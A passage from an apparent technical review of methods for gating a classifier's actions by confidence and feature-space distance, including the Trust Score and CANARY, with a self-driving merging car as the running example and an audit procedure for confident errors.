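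Feature collapse occurs when a network gives different inputs nearly the same internal representation. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of clothing. In two older network designs, the features of the clothing overlapped with those of the digits. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links the problem to neural collapse, the tendency of a trained network to give all inputs of one class similar or identical features.

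Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, offer a proof for the case where all the training data come from one domain, such as medical scans. Features that mark an image as a scan are the same throughout training and don't help to tell one disease from another, so a network that keeps only what it needs to predict its labels discards them. Real networks discard less than the theorem assumes, but they still show the effect. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, networks trained on medical images also accepted 53% of handwritten digits.

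Features from a large network trained on varied images fail in the opposite way. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a nearest-neighbour check on such features accepted only 0.9% of images from other domains, but 79.7% of images of unfamiliar classes from the same domain. Their remedy is to use the general features to reject images from outside the domain, then the specialised features to look for unfamiliar classes. The equivalent for the merging car is to keep a distance check on the raw closing speed alongside any check on learned features.

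### Changing an image while its scores stay the same

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, measured how much a classifier can ignore. They built a network in which every step can be reversed, so its final numbers determine the input image exactly. For ImageNet, the classifier used 1,000 of those numbers as class scores and ignored the rest. Its error rate was 29.5%, about the same as the 30.4% of ResNet18, a common network.

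The researchers took the class scores from one image and the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second one, yet the network gave it exactly the first image's probabilities for all 1,000 classes. They could combine almost any image content with any set of scores. ResNet152, an ordinary network that can't be run backwards, had the same weakness when they searched for images whose scores nearly matched a given set.

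A network can ignore information that distinguishes the classes even when it is highly accurate and has plentiful training data. In a simpler test, a network learned to tell which of two spheres a point lay on, one with ten times the radius of the other. It was 100% accurate, but the researchers could still move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction. They attribute this to the training loss, which encourages a network to find enough information to predict the labels but not to use the rest.

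Neither confidence nor a distance between class scores can detect the kind of change made in these images. A distance that included the internal numbers the classifier ignores would have detected it, so the check's result depends on which of the network's internal numbers it uses. The images were made on purpose, so they don't show how often a robot would encounter one.

### A condition against feature collapse

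One line of work tries to prevent feature collapse during training. Let h(x) be the features a network computes from input x, and let d be a distance between inputs. The two-sided Lipschitz condition requires constants L₁ and L₂, both above 0, such that for every pair of inputs

L₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × d(x, x′)

The left side prevents collapse by requiring inputs that are far apart to have features some distance apart. The right side prevents tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. The merging car example violates the left side. State B is at distance 6 from the 15 m demonstration, but the distance between their features is 0, so no positive L₁ satisfies the condition.

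*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) enforces the condition approximately with spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer's weights can stretch any difference between inputs. By itself, this helps only with the upper bound. The lower bound comes from residual blocks, which add their input to whatever they compute, so the output is x + g(x). If g changes by at most α times the change in x, two inputs a distance d apart leave the block between (1 − α) × d and (1 + α) × d apart. Over n blocks, L₁ is (1 − α)ⁿ and L₂ is (1 + α)ⁿ.

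This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, L₁ is about 0.001, so two states that are 6 apart could end up 0.006 apart and still satisfy the condition. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a network cannot strictly preserve distance when it reduces the number of dimensions, and that doing so would probably be undesirable because it would stop the network from learning much. A system may also meet only one of the condition's two limits. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) applies spectral normalisation to the last layers of a network and notes that this enforces only the upper limit, and only in those layers. A reviewer of a "distance-aware" system should check which limits hold, and for which layers.

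Their method, SNGP, combines spectral normalisation with a final layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples in feature space. This is meant to bring the probabilities closer together in unfamiliar states. They prove that equal probabilities give the smallest worst-case loss when nothing is known about the right answer. For the merging car, that means a probability of 0.5 for each action, so the car would ask.

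Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, or DDU, is simpler. Mukhoti and colleagues keep the ordinary final layer and spectral normalisation. After training, they fit a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and treat an input as unfamiliar if its features are improbable under all of these distributions. They use the classifier's own probabilities only to detect ambiguity, as in Confident Execution.

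DDU did well at detecting unusual images. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022), Postels, Segu and colleagues tested whether such scores could also separate a network's right answers from its wrong ones as conditions worsened. They corrupted small photographs with noise and blur. They also trained networks to label every pixel of simulated street scenes at midday, then tested them with a lower sun and rain. The AUROCs in the table's first column come from Mukhoti and colleagues, and those in the other two come from Postels and colleagues, who used different networks.

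| Method | Unusual images from familiar ones | Right from wrong, corrupted photographs | Right from wrong, simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier's probabilities | 0.944 | 0.782 | 0.854 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.673 | 0.467 |
| Ensemble | 0.977 | 0.850 | 0.863 |

DDU has the best score in the first column and the worst in the other two. In the driving test it was worse than guessing. Only the last two columns matter for a gate, so a designer who had seen only the first would have chosen badly. Postels and colleagues also found that enforcing the Lipschitz condition more strongly did not reliably improve the scores. They suspect the problem is the input distance d. Spectral normalisation preserves ordinary Euclidean distance, which is a poor measure of how similar two images are.

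### Sensitivity against invariance

Making a network less sensitive to small changes can make it miss important ones. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on a network that classifies handwritten digits. For 87% of the test images, the network was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct answer as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then altered digits within that limit so that people would read them as different digits. The network agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an automatic method and on only 12% of those altered by hand. On many of the altered images, the guarantee prevented the network from changing its answer even though the correct answer had changed.

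No single radius suits every example. In the merging example, with the original units, the right action changes at a distance of 0.16 from the demonstrated 11 m gap and 3.0 from the 20 m gap. A classifier forced to keep the same action within 1.5 of every demonstration would be wrong in some cases close to the first, and could still change its action needlessly between 1.5 and 3.0 from the second. Rescaling the features reduces this mismatch but can't remove it, since some demonstrations will always lie close to the boundary between actions.

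### The length of a feature vector

The problem of units also arises inside a network. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that feature vectors vary greatly in length, and that in many networks Mahalanobis distance grows with that length. An unusual image with a short feature vector can therefore pass as familiar. Blank and single-colour images often have short vectors, which helps explain why distance checks sometimes accept them.

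The correction divides each feature vector by its length, so that only its direction counts. Over 44 networks trained on ImageNet, the share of unusual images that Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9% on average. The improvement was clearest on 17 kinds of simple artificial image. Three networks failed on 5, 10 and 14 of these kinds before the correction, and on none of them afterwards.

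The correction takes little computation and needs no retraining, but it made three of the 44 networks slightly worse. Müller and Hein found that the lengths were already well behaved in two of these. The correction also cannot undo feature collapse, because two inputs with identical features still have identical features after the division. Accepting more than a third of unusual images is also a poor result for a safety check.

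### Whether better distances can solve the problem

The objection by Li and colleagues still applies after such corrections, because a new kind of input can have ordinary features. To find out how well a better distance could do, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both ordinary and unusual images. It had information that no real detector would have, so they treat its performance as an upper limit for any distance in those features. Even with features from the largest network they tried, which was trained on images from across the internet, the classifier fell more than 5% short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of unusual images.

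Training on examples of unusual inputs helps only if later unusual inputs resemble those examples. In one test, a network learned to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another test, teaching a network to be uncertain about images from outside its task also lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on corrupted versions of the images it was supposed to handle.

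*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) offers a partial reply, tracing one failure to the test rather than the detector. A method for spotting unfamiliar documents had scored an AUROC of 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The documents meant to be unfamiliar were memos, but the training data and the reference set used to measure distance also contained memos, so the detector correctly classed them as familiar. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the score rose to 0.911.

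This mistake doesn't explain the broader results, though. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and unusual image sets for signs of it, and only one looked suspicious, because that pair is difficult. In 19 settings free of the mistake, a simple classifier trained on labeled examples of both familiar and unusual inputs separated them with AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00, and no distance method matched it. For one internet discussion group about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 0.882 while the distance methods scored between 0.51 and 0.60. The features held most of the information needed, but the distance gave it too little weight. This supports Li and colleagues' view that a designer can't choose the right weights without some idea of what will be unfamiliar.

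### Testing a representation before using it

A designer usually has some idea of which situations matter. The people who run a self-driving car that merges into traffic, for example, can list approaching cars, rain, trailers and broken sensors, create or record examples of each, and test a representation on them before relying on it.

The quickest way to test a representation is with pairs of states. Some pairs should look alike but need different actions, such as a 15 m gap with and without a car approaching at 6 m/s. Others should look different but need the same action, such as one scene in sun and in shade. A useful representation puts the states in the first kind of pair further apart than those in the second. Raw pixels may fail on the sun-and-shade pair, and the merging car's z fails on the pair with the approaching car. Blank images and pure noise are also worth adding for any system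 with a camera.

Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, proposes a direct test for feature collapse, developed for a system that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway:

1. Choose one meaningful quantity, such as the aircraft's sideways offset, and set aside the examples with the largest 10% and smallest 10% of its values.
2. Retrain the network on the rest.
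3. Find the interval that contains 98% of the network's values for that quantity on the training examples.
4. Run the network on the examples set aside. At most 2% of them should fall inside the interval.

If many do, the network represents extreme cases as ordinary ones. The merging car would pass this test for gap length, because z rises steadily with the gap. The demonstrations can't be used to test closing speed, because its value is 0 in all of them. If approaching cars were added from another source, z would fail the test.

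Another test follows the method of Li and Balachandran. The designer trains a simple classifier to separate familiar states from one kind of unfamiliar state, then tests it on held-out examples. Running the test first on the raw record and then on the learned features shows where the information that separates the two is lost. If the reference set contains any of the unfamiliar examples, the distance check will fail for the same reason it did with the memos.

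| Can a classifier separate them from the raw record? | From the features used for distance? | Does the distance check stop them? | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | State C, with its unrecorded car | Add a sensor or another measurement |
| Yes | No | No | State B, with distance measured in z | Add the raw measurement, or use other features |
| Yes | Yes | No | State B, with closing speed in tens of m/s | Rescale the features, or remove irrelevant ones |
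| Yes | Yes | Yes | State B, with closing speed in m/s | Nothing for this kind of state; test the next kind |

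## Comparing the state with past examples of the chosen action

Because the plain distance check ignores the label of the nearest demonstration, it can let the car merge in a state close to one where the teacher stayed. Suppose the teacher has added the demonstration of staying at a 15 m gap with a closing speed of 6 m/s, but nobody has retrained the classifier. At 15 m and 5 m/s, the classifier still outputs "merge" with a confidence of 0.982. The new demonstration is at a distance of 1, within the threshold of 2.0, so the state passes both checks.

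### The Trust Score

Measuring the distance to each action's examples separately exposes this conflict. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, turned the comparison into a score that works with any trained classifier:

1. For each action, discard a chosen share of the most isolated examples, which may be outliers.
2. Measure the distance from the current state to the nearest remaining example of the chosen action, and to the nearest remaining example of any other action.
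3. Compute the ratio

Trust Score = distance to nearest example of another action / distance to nearest example of the chosen action

A score below 1 means that the closest example has a different label from the one the classifier chose. Jiang and colleagues leave the threshold to the designer, but 1 is a natural starting point.

At 15 m and 5 m/s, the nearest "stay" example is 1 away and the nearest "merge" example is 5 away. The Trust Score is 1/5, so the car asks. The table compares this state with three others in which the classifier chooses "merge". Its values are based on the assumptions that the designer discards no examples and that the longest gap at which the teacher stayed in steady traffic was 10.5 m.

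| Gap | Closing speed | Nearest "merge" | Nearest "stay" | Trust Score | Distance check at 2.0 | Trust Score check at 1 | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 5 m/s | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | Merges | Asks | Stay |
| 13.5 m | 1.4 m/s | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | Merges | Merges | Stay |
| 15 m (state C) | 0 m/s | 0 | 4.5 | Infinite | Merges | Merges | Stay |
| 25 m | 0 m/s | 5 | 11.7 | 2.3 | Asks | Merges | Merge |

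The Trust Score avoids the needless question at the clear 25 m gap. But it lets the car merge at 13.5 m and 1.4 m/s, and it gives state C the highest possible score, because the nearest demonstration in both cases is a safe merge.

Discarding outliers can remove the one example that matters. The "stay" demonstration at 6 m/s is far from all the others, so an outlier filter that discards even one "stay" demonstration discards this one. The score at 15 m and 5 m/s then rises from 0.2 to 1.35, and the car merges. The published code includes another filter, which drops examples whose neighbours mostly have different labels. It would discard the same demonstration, since the examples nearest to it are merges. A rare but correct demonstration can look like a mistake, so a person should review whatever a filter removes.

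The ratio also doesn't measure how unfamiliar a state is. Before the teacher added the new demonstration, state B was at a distance of 6 from the nearest "merge" example and 7.5 from the nearest "stay" example, so its Trust Score was 1.25. At a closing speed of 20 m/s the score would have been 1.02, and at higher speeds it would get closer to 1 but never fall below it. A gate therefore still needs the plain distance check, even though that check will again cause an unnecessary question at 25 m.

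### What the guarantee covers

Jiang and colleagues prove a link between the Trust Score and the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always chooses the action most likely to be right given the record. The proof assumes that one action is more likely to be right than another if the state's distance to the first action's main group of examples is less than 1 − γ times its distance to the second's. The constant γ is a margin that depends on the task.

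With high probability, given enough data, the classifier then disagrees with the Bayes-optimal one if the score is far enough below 1 − γ, and agrees with it if the score is far enough above 1 / (1 − γ). For γ = 0.1, these limits are 0.9 and 1.11, and scores between them support neither conclusion.

State B violates the assumption because, before the teacher's new demonstration, it was closer to the "merge" examples even though staying was right. State C does not necessarily violate it, since the Bayes-optimal classifier would also choose to merge there if hidden cars are rare. Jiang and colleagues state that their theorem concerns unreasonable decisions and does not guarantee that every wrong one will be detected.

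The amount of data needed can also grow very quickly with the number of features. One term in their error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2D)), where n is the number of examples and D the number of features. Halving this term takes 16 times as many examples with 2 features and about a trillion times as many with 20. They prove that a smaller number can replace D when the data lie close to a lower-dimensional surface, which may happen when many features vary together.

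### Early results

The Trust Score identified right and wrong predictions better than confidence did on five small tabular data sets, for each of three types of classifier. Its advantage shrank as Jiang and colleagues trained a network to higher accuracy. It offered little or no improvement on three image data sets, and they call the result on a fourth, CIFAR-100, essentially negative.

Later tests gave mixed results. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, compared it with confidence and with their own method, which trains a small network on the classifier's probabilities and the similarity to several neighbours from each class. The table gives some of their AUROCs for separating right predictions from wrong ones.

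| Task | Classifier | Confidence | Trust Score | Trained combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising letters | Logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.991 |
| Recognising letters | Random forest | 0.939 | 0.910 | 0.965 |
| Predicting credit-card default | Neural network | 0.690 | 0.602 | 0.697 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Neural network | 0.837 | 0.870 | 0.875 |

Logistic regression can only separate letters with straight boundaries, which probably explains why neighbours help it so much. A random forest can form more complicated boundaries, and with that classifier the Trust Score was worse than confidence. The trained combination did best in all four rows, but it needs labeled examples beyond those used to train the classifier. On one data set, it tended to give less weight to a class's neighbours when it gave more to that class's probability (correlation −0.90).

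The Trust Score also depends on how well the features separate the classes. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested nine scores on six sets of medical images, and none consistently beat confidence. The Trust Score did well on several sets but badly on kidney cells and on chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia. The network's features for different classes overlapped more in both of these sets.

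### A benchmark based on errors

Researchers usually judge distance methods by how well they detect unusual inputs. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that users need to know whether the classifier is wrong. A network trained on some breeds of ape may correctly recognise another breed as an ape, and a method that flags the picture as unusual would then reject a correct answer. The usual evaluation also ignores whether the method catches wrong answers on ordinary pictures.

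They therefore tested methods from several research fields on the same task, ranking a classifier's right answers above its wrong ones. The tests covered ordinary images, damaged images, new varieties of known classes, and entirely new classes. The main measure was the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible thresholds, so lower is better. The table shows results for a large image network trained on CIFAR-100, with either confidence or Mahalanobis distance as the score.

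| Test images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Damaged by noise, blur and similar effects | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes from a set of small photographs | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Distance was better only on the new photographs. Across all the data sets, Jaeger and colleagues found that no published method beat confidence over a realistic range of failures. Methods built to detect unusual inputs did best mainly when the images came from classes far outside the task. A later review of the field, in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), also reports that elaborate alternatives rarely outperform scores computed from a classifier's ordinary output.

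They also found that rounding can make confidence look worse than it is. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can round many very high probabilities to exactly 1, which erases the differences between them. On one network trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered the AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. Computing the probabilities with 64-bit numbers nearly eliminated the problem. That change is worth trying before adding a distance check, since no method in the studies above offers such a large gain on an accurate network for so little work.

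### Directions that confidence ignores

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked for information that a distance could add to confidence. Confidence is a single number, so for any given image, small changes to the network's features alter it fastest in one direction and barely affect it at right angles to that direction. ViT-B/16, a common image network, has 768 features, so confidence is almost insensitive to small changes in 767 of 768 independent directions.

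In the merging car example, the direction that matters is always gap length, and closing speed is at right angles to it. In a neural network, the direction that matters varies from image to image, so a large change at right angles to it can still affect confidence. Any single number computed from 768 features has the same limitation, so the argument only shows where extra information might be found.

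Shin and Kim measured distance in different ways and combined each version with confidence to see which information helps. Comparing an image only with examples of its predicted class, instead of with all examples, raised the AUROC of distance alone by 5.6 percentage points. With confidence added, the advantage fell to about 0.2 points, because the confidence score already contained most of the information from the class comparison. Limiting the comparison to the predicted class still mattered for unusual natural photographs, where distance to examples of all classes sometimes made the combined score worse.

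### How CANARY works

Their method, CANARY, removes the directions in which the features vary most and measures distance in what remains. It needs no retraining of the classifier:

1. Collect the features of all training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to identify the top 512 directions.
3. Subtract the average feature vector from each image's features and remove the part that lies along those 512 directions. The remainder is called the residual. For ViT-B/16 it has 256 dimensions.
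4. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th-nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
5. Convert the distance to a typicality score, which is the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert confidence in the same way, to the share of those images with no higher confidence.
6. Combine the two shares as

S = w × ln(confidence share) + (1 − w) × ln(typicality share)

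A higher S means the prediction is more likely to be right. The designer chooses the weight w using ordinary validation images. Shin and Kim split the set in half, chose w on one half and measured AUROC on the other, so that they didn't test a weight on the same images they used to choose it. They repeated this with five random splits.

The weight w determines how much an unusual residual matters. Suppose an image has a confidence share of 0.9 but a typicality share of 0.01. With w = 0.95, the value chosen for ViT-B/16, it gets the same S as an image of average typicality with a confidence share of 0.73. A gate that rejects the lowest tenth of images would probably still accept it. With w = 0.70, the value for the EfficientNet-B4 network, the equivalent confidence share is 0.17.

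The same method suits the merging car if the designer applies it to the raw measurements. The original demonstrations vary only in gap length, so the first principal direction is gap length and the residual is closing speed. State B is highly unusual because its residual is 6, while every "merge" demonstration has a residual of 0. A clear 25 m gap has a residual of 0, so it causes no false alarm. State C also has a residual of 0. The method would not work on the classifier's internal number z, because of feature collapse.

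### Results on altered and unusual photographs

Shin and Kim tested five networks trained on ImageNet on 77 test sets each, for 385 cases in all. Seventy-five of the sets contain images damaged in one of 15 ways at one of five strengths. The other two contain natural changes. ImageNet-A has photographs that networks tend to misclassify, and ImageNet-R has drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. The table gives the average AUROC for ranking right predictions above wrong ones.

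| Network | Confidence | Plain nearest neighbours | Trust Score | CANARY | CANARY's gain over confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.494 | 0.826 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8389 | 0.627 | 0.784 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.525 or 0.726 | 0.836 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.8298 | 0.726 | 0.827 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.684 or 0.760 | 0.807 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

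(Some averages for the two older methods come from combining the paper's more detailed results. For plain neighbours on two networks, those results disagree with the paper's own summary, so the table gives both figures.)

Plain nearest neighbours, the method that Sun and colleagues use to detect unfamiliar images, ranked ViT-B/16's errors no better than chance. Scaling feature vectors to equal length, which often helps a distance detect unusual images, raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on this network only from 0.423 to 0.456, still below the 0.5 expected by chance. In a separate test on damaged CIFAR-100 images, plain neighbours scored 0.299 and 0.264 on two networks, so wrong predictions were usually closer to the training examples than right ones. At least some of these failures probably occur because many errors are confusions between similar classes. For example, an image that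 falls between two breeds of dog can be close to training examples of both.

CANARY improves only slightly on confidence. Given 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction from ViT-B/16, it ranks the right one higher in about 8 more pairs than confidence does, and still misranks about 1,455. On EfficientNet-B4, it ranks about 88 more pairs correctly. The largest improvement in these tests was for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R, where AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.841. These figures cover predictions at every level of confidence, so they do not show how many errors with confidence above a threshold such as 0.9 CANARY would catch.

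CANARY's main advantage is that it almost never did worse than confidence. The main measure was the average error rate among accepted predictions over all thresholds, minus the rate for a perfect ranking. CANARY matched or beat confidence in 382 of the 385 cases on this measure and in 379 on AUROC, where its largest loss was 0.0002. The Trust Score matched or beat confidence on AUROC in only 17 cases and fell short by as much as 0.133. But the 385 cases are far from independent, because 375 of them apply the same 15 kinds of damage to the same five networks.

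CANARY helped more when confidence was a poorer guide. Shin and Kim checked this with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in the last stage of training. In one, confidence had an AUROC of 0.878 on ordinary images, and CANARY added 0.0008 on altered images. In the other, confidence had an AUROC of 0.865 on ordinary images, and CANARY added 0.0042 on altered images. A designer can therefore estimate the benefit from ordinary validation images before building CANARY.

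The comparison also takes little memory and time. The stored residuals for ViT-B/16 take up about 0.6 GB, and checking one image adds about 50 microseconds on a desktop graphics card.

### Inputs typical of the wrong class

Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect an error when the input is typical of the wrong class. Such an input has high confidence and an ordinary residual, so both parts of the score are high. State C is the equivalent case in the merging example.

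They argue that this affects only some of the difficult natural images, and CANARY did improve the ranking slightly on ImageNet-A. But its AUROC there was only 0.687 on ViT-B/16. They suggest also measuring how close the input is to the boundary between classes, or checking the raw input. Neither would help in state C, because both use only the recorded features.

### What the newer result changes

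Jaeger and colleagues mostly tested other scores as replacements for confidence, and the newer results support their conclusion about distance. Even CANARY's residual distance, used alone, had an AUROC of 0.747 on ViT-B/16's ordinary validation images, compared with 0.878 for confidence. However, the newer results also support using the two together. Adding a carefully chosen distance to confidence can improve the ranking across many kinds of altered image, with almost no risk of making it worse in the conditions tested.

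Those conditions were narrower than those in the earlier benchmark, which also included wildlife photographs, tissue samples and images from new classes. Shin and Kim also tested their method on ObjectNet, a separate collection of photographs of everyday objects, where it matched or beat confidence on all five networks. But they did not test it on new classes, where confidence is weakest, or on a system that chooses actions.

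Combining distance with confidence does not always improve the ranking of errors. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured the distance from an image's features to the average of its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.923 and distance alone 0.822, but a formula combining both with entropy, a measure related to confidence, reached only 0.881. The study trained one network once and fitted the formula on 1,000 images with only 76 errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other systems. It also fitted the formula to predict the probability of an error, whereas Shin and Kim chose their weight to give the best ranking.

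Features from a different source can add more information. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) describes a method that supplements the confidence of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, with information from an image encoder. AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.887 on photographs of flowers and by similar amounts on textures and aircraft, but it did not improve on pets.

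A worse ranking reduces how often a system can act alone. Gogulapati set thresholds using 1,000 labeled images, with a statistical margin to keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 5%. Using entropy alone, the system accepted 84.8% of the test images. Using the formula that included distance, it accepted 80.6%, with a similar error rate. With only 250 labeled images, no threshold on that formula could meet the 5% limit with the required margin.

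## Testing for confident errors before release

An AUROC measured on photographs can't show how many confident errors a particular gate will let through in traffic. An auditor has to count them using states that weren't used to build the system.

### The audit procedure

1. Freeze everything that affects a decision, including the classifier, the features and their units, the stored demonstrations and both thresholds.
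2. Draw a random sample of states from the conditions in which the system will work. Leave out any state that someone used for training or for choosing a threshold.
3. Ask a person who doesn't know the system's choice or its confidence to label the right action in each state. This person should see the video as well as the record, and may name actions that the classifier lacks.
4. Run the gate on every state. Record the chosen action, the confidence, the distance and the result of each check, even if the other check has already stopped the action.
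5. Count the right and wrong actions that each check stopped.
6. Examine every wrong action that passed both checks, and look for common causes.

If the designer changes a threshold after seeing the results, the next audit needs new states. Otherwise the designer could raise the confidence threshold above the most confident error in the sample and report a selective risk of zero.

Suppose an auditor samples 10,000 merging decisions and the car's classifier chooses wrongly in 300 of them. The confidence check stops 200 of these errors, and the distance check stops 40 of the remaining 100. The two checks also stop 1,740 right actions.

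| Result | Right actions | Wrong actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped by confidence | 1,100 | 200 | 1,300 |
| Stopped by distance only | 640 | 40 | 680 |
| Let through | 7,960 | 60 | 8,020 |
| Total | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

Coverage is 8,020 / 10,000 = 80.2%, and selective risk is 60 / 8,020, or about 0.75%. If the states are independent, the 95% interval for selective risk runs from about 0.57% to 0.96%.

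In the table, the confidence check leads to 6.5 questions for every error it stops, and adding the distance check leads to another 17 for each additional error stopped. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, adding the distance check is worthwhile only if an error is more than 17 times as bad as a question. Some of the 200 errors may have failed both checks, so the auditor needs both results for every state to work out what would happen if the designer removed one of the checks.

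An audit should count needless caution as well as danger, because otherwise a car could avoid merging errors by never merging. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for policies whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect. An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a limit on safety violations, so a policy can't pass by giving up early.

### A cluster of errors behind a low average

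Suppose 45 of the 60 confident errors occurred when another car was closing from behind at 1 to 1.5 m/s. Such states can pass both checks, as the one with a 13.5 m gap and a closing speed of 1.4 m/s did. If the gate accepted the action in 150 such states, the error rate among them is 30%. The other 7,870 accepted actions include 15 errors, a rate of 0.19%.

Neither the classifier's 97% overall accuracy nor the 0.75% selective risk reveals this cluster. On a busier road, slowly closing cars might make up a fifth of the accepted actions, and selective risk would then rise to about 6% with the same classifier and gate.

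*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) calls a group of cases an error slice if they share a recognisable attribute and the classifier is wrong far more often on them than on cases without that attribute.

Average confidence may also fail to reveal the group for which a model is least accurate. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) compares a model's confidence and accuracy across twelve groups of people. Average confidence was nearly the same in every group, between 0.559 and 0.582, but accuracy ranged from 44.3% to 54.8%.

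Raising the confidence threshold can even lower a classifier's accuracy on a group it already handles poorly. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested classifiers on five data sets where they pick up misleading cues. One task was to find fluid around the lung in X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

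Jones and colleagues found that raising the confidence threshold on photographs of celebrities increased average accuracy but reduced accuracy in the worst group. On a task about pairs of sentences, they raised the threshold until the classifier answered only half the questions. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. When they trained classifiers to perform about equally well on every group, raising the threshold helped all the groups, but this training required them to know the groups in advance.

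An auditor can report selective risk separately for situations the operator has listed, such as rain, trailers and approaching cars. The auditor has to search for situations that nobody has listed.

### Why labeling uncertain cases misses confident errors

Labels are expensive, so engineers often label only the cases on which a classifier is least confident. This helps improve the classifier near its decision boundary, but it is a poor way to audit a gate. In the merging audit, labeling the 1,300 least confident decisions would reveal 200 errors, all of which the gate already stops, and none of the 60 that it lets through.

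*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) explains when a model's uncertainty is a useful guide to which examples to label. To estimate an average from few labels, the best plan is to sample more heavily where the model's errors are largest. Uncertainty can substitute for error only if the two rise together. The paper proposes a sampling rule designed to be at least as precise as both uniform sampling and sampling by uncertainty.

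An auditor who samples some states more heavily than others has to correct the error rate for it. Suppose the auditor labels all 150 accepted states with a slowly closing car and a random fifth of the other 7,870. This takes 1,724 labels and might reveal 45 errors in the first group and 3 in the second. Because only a fifth of the second group was labeled, each error found there represents about five, and the corrected estimate is (45 + 3 × 5) / 8,020 = 0.75%. The raw rate, 48 / 1,724 = 2.8%, is nearly four times as high.

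*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines a correction for uneven sampling with predictions from another model. The estimate stays unbiased and needs substantially fewer labels to reach a given precision. However, the theory behind the confidence intervals applies to large samples, so the intervals may be unreliable when an audit finds only a few errors.

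### The search for unknown unknowns

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) developed an early automated search for confident errors. They call low-confidence errors "known unknowns" and high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns". In their example, a classifier is trained on photographs of black dogs and white or brown cats. If it relies on colour, it confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

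The search assumes that confident errors gather in certain parts of the data and that the available features can describe those parts. It needs only the classifier's answers and confidence, and proceeds in two stages:

1. Take the cases that the classifier confidently assigned to a class in which mistakes are costly. Divide them into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description such as "gap above 12 m and closing speed above 1 m/s".
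2. Spend the labeling budget one case at a time. Label one case from each group, then repeatedly choose the group with the highest score and label a random case from it.

The second stage is a multi-armed bandit, a method named after slot machines for dividing a budget between options with unknown payoffs. Leaving aside the cost of each label, a group's score is roughly

average errors per label + √(2 × ln N / n)

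where N is the number of labels so far and n is the number in this group. Suppose 5 labels in one group have revealed 2 errors and 15 labels in another have revealed none. The scores are 0.40 + 1.09 = 1.49 and 0 + 0.63 = 0.63, so the next label goes to the first group. The square root keeps the search from abandoning a group after a few unlucky draws. The full method also gives less weight to older labels, because labeling a case removes it from the group and changes the share of errors left there.

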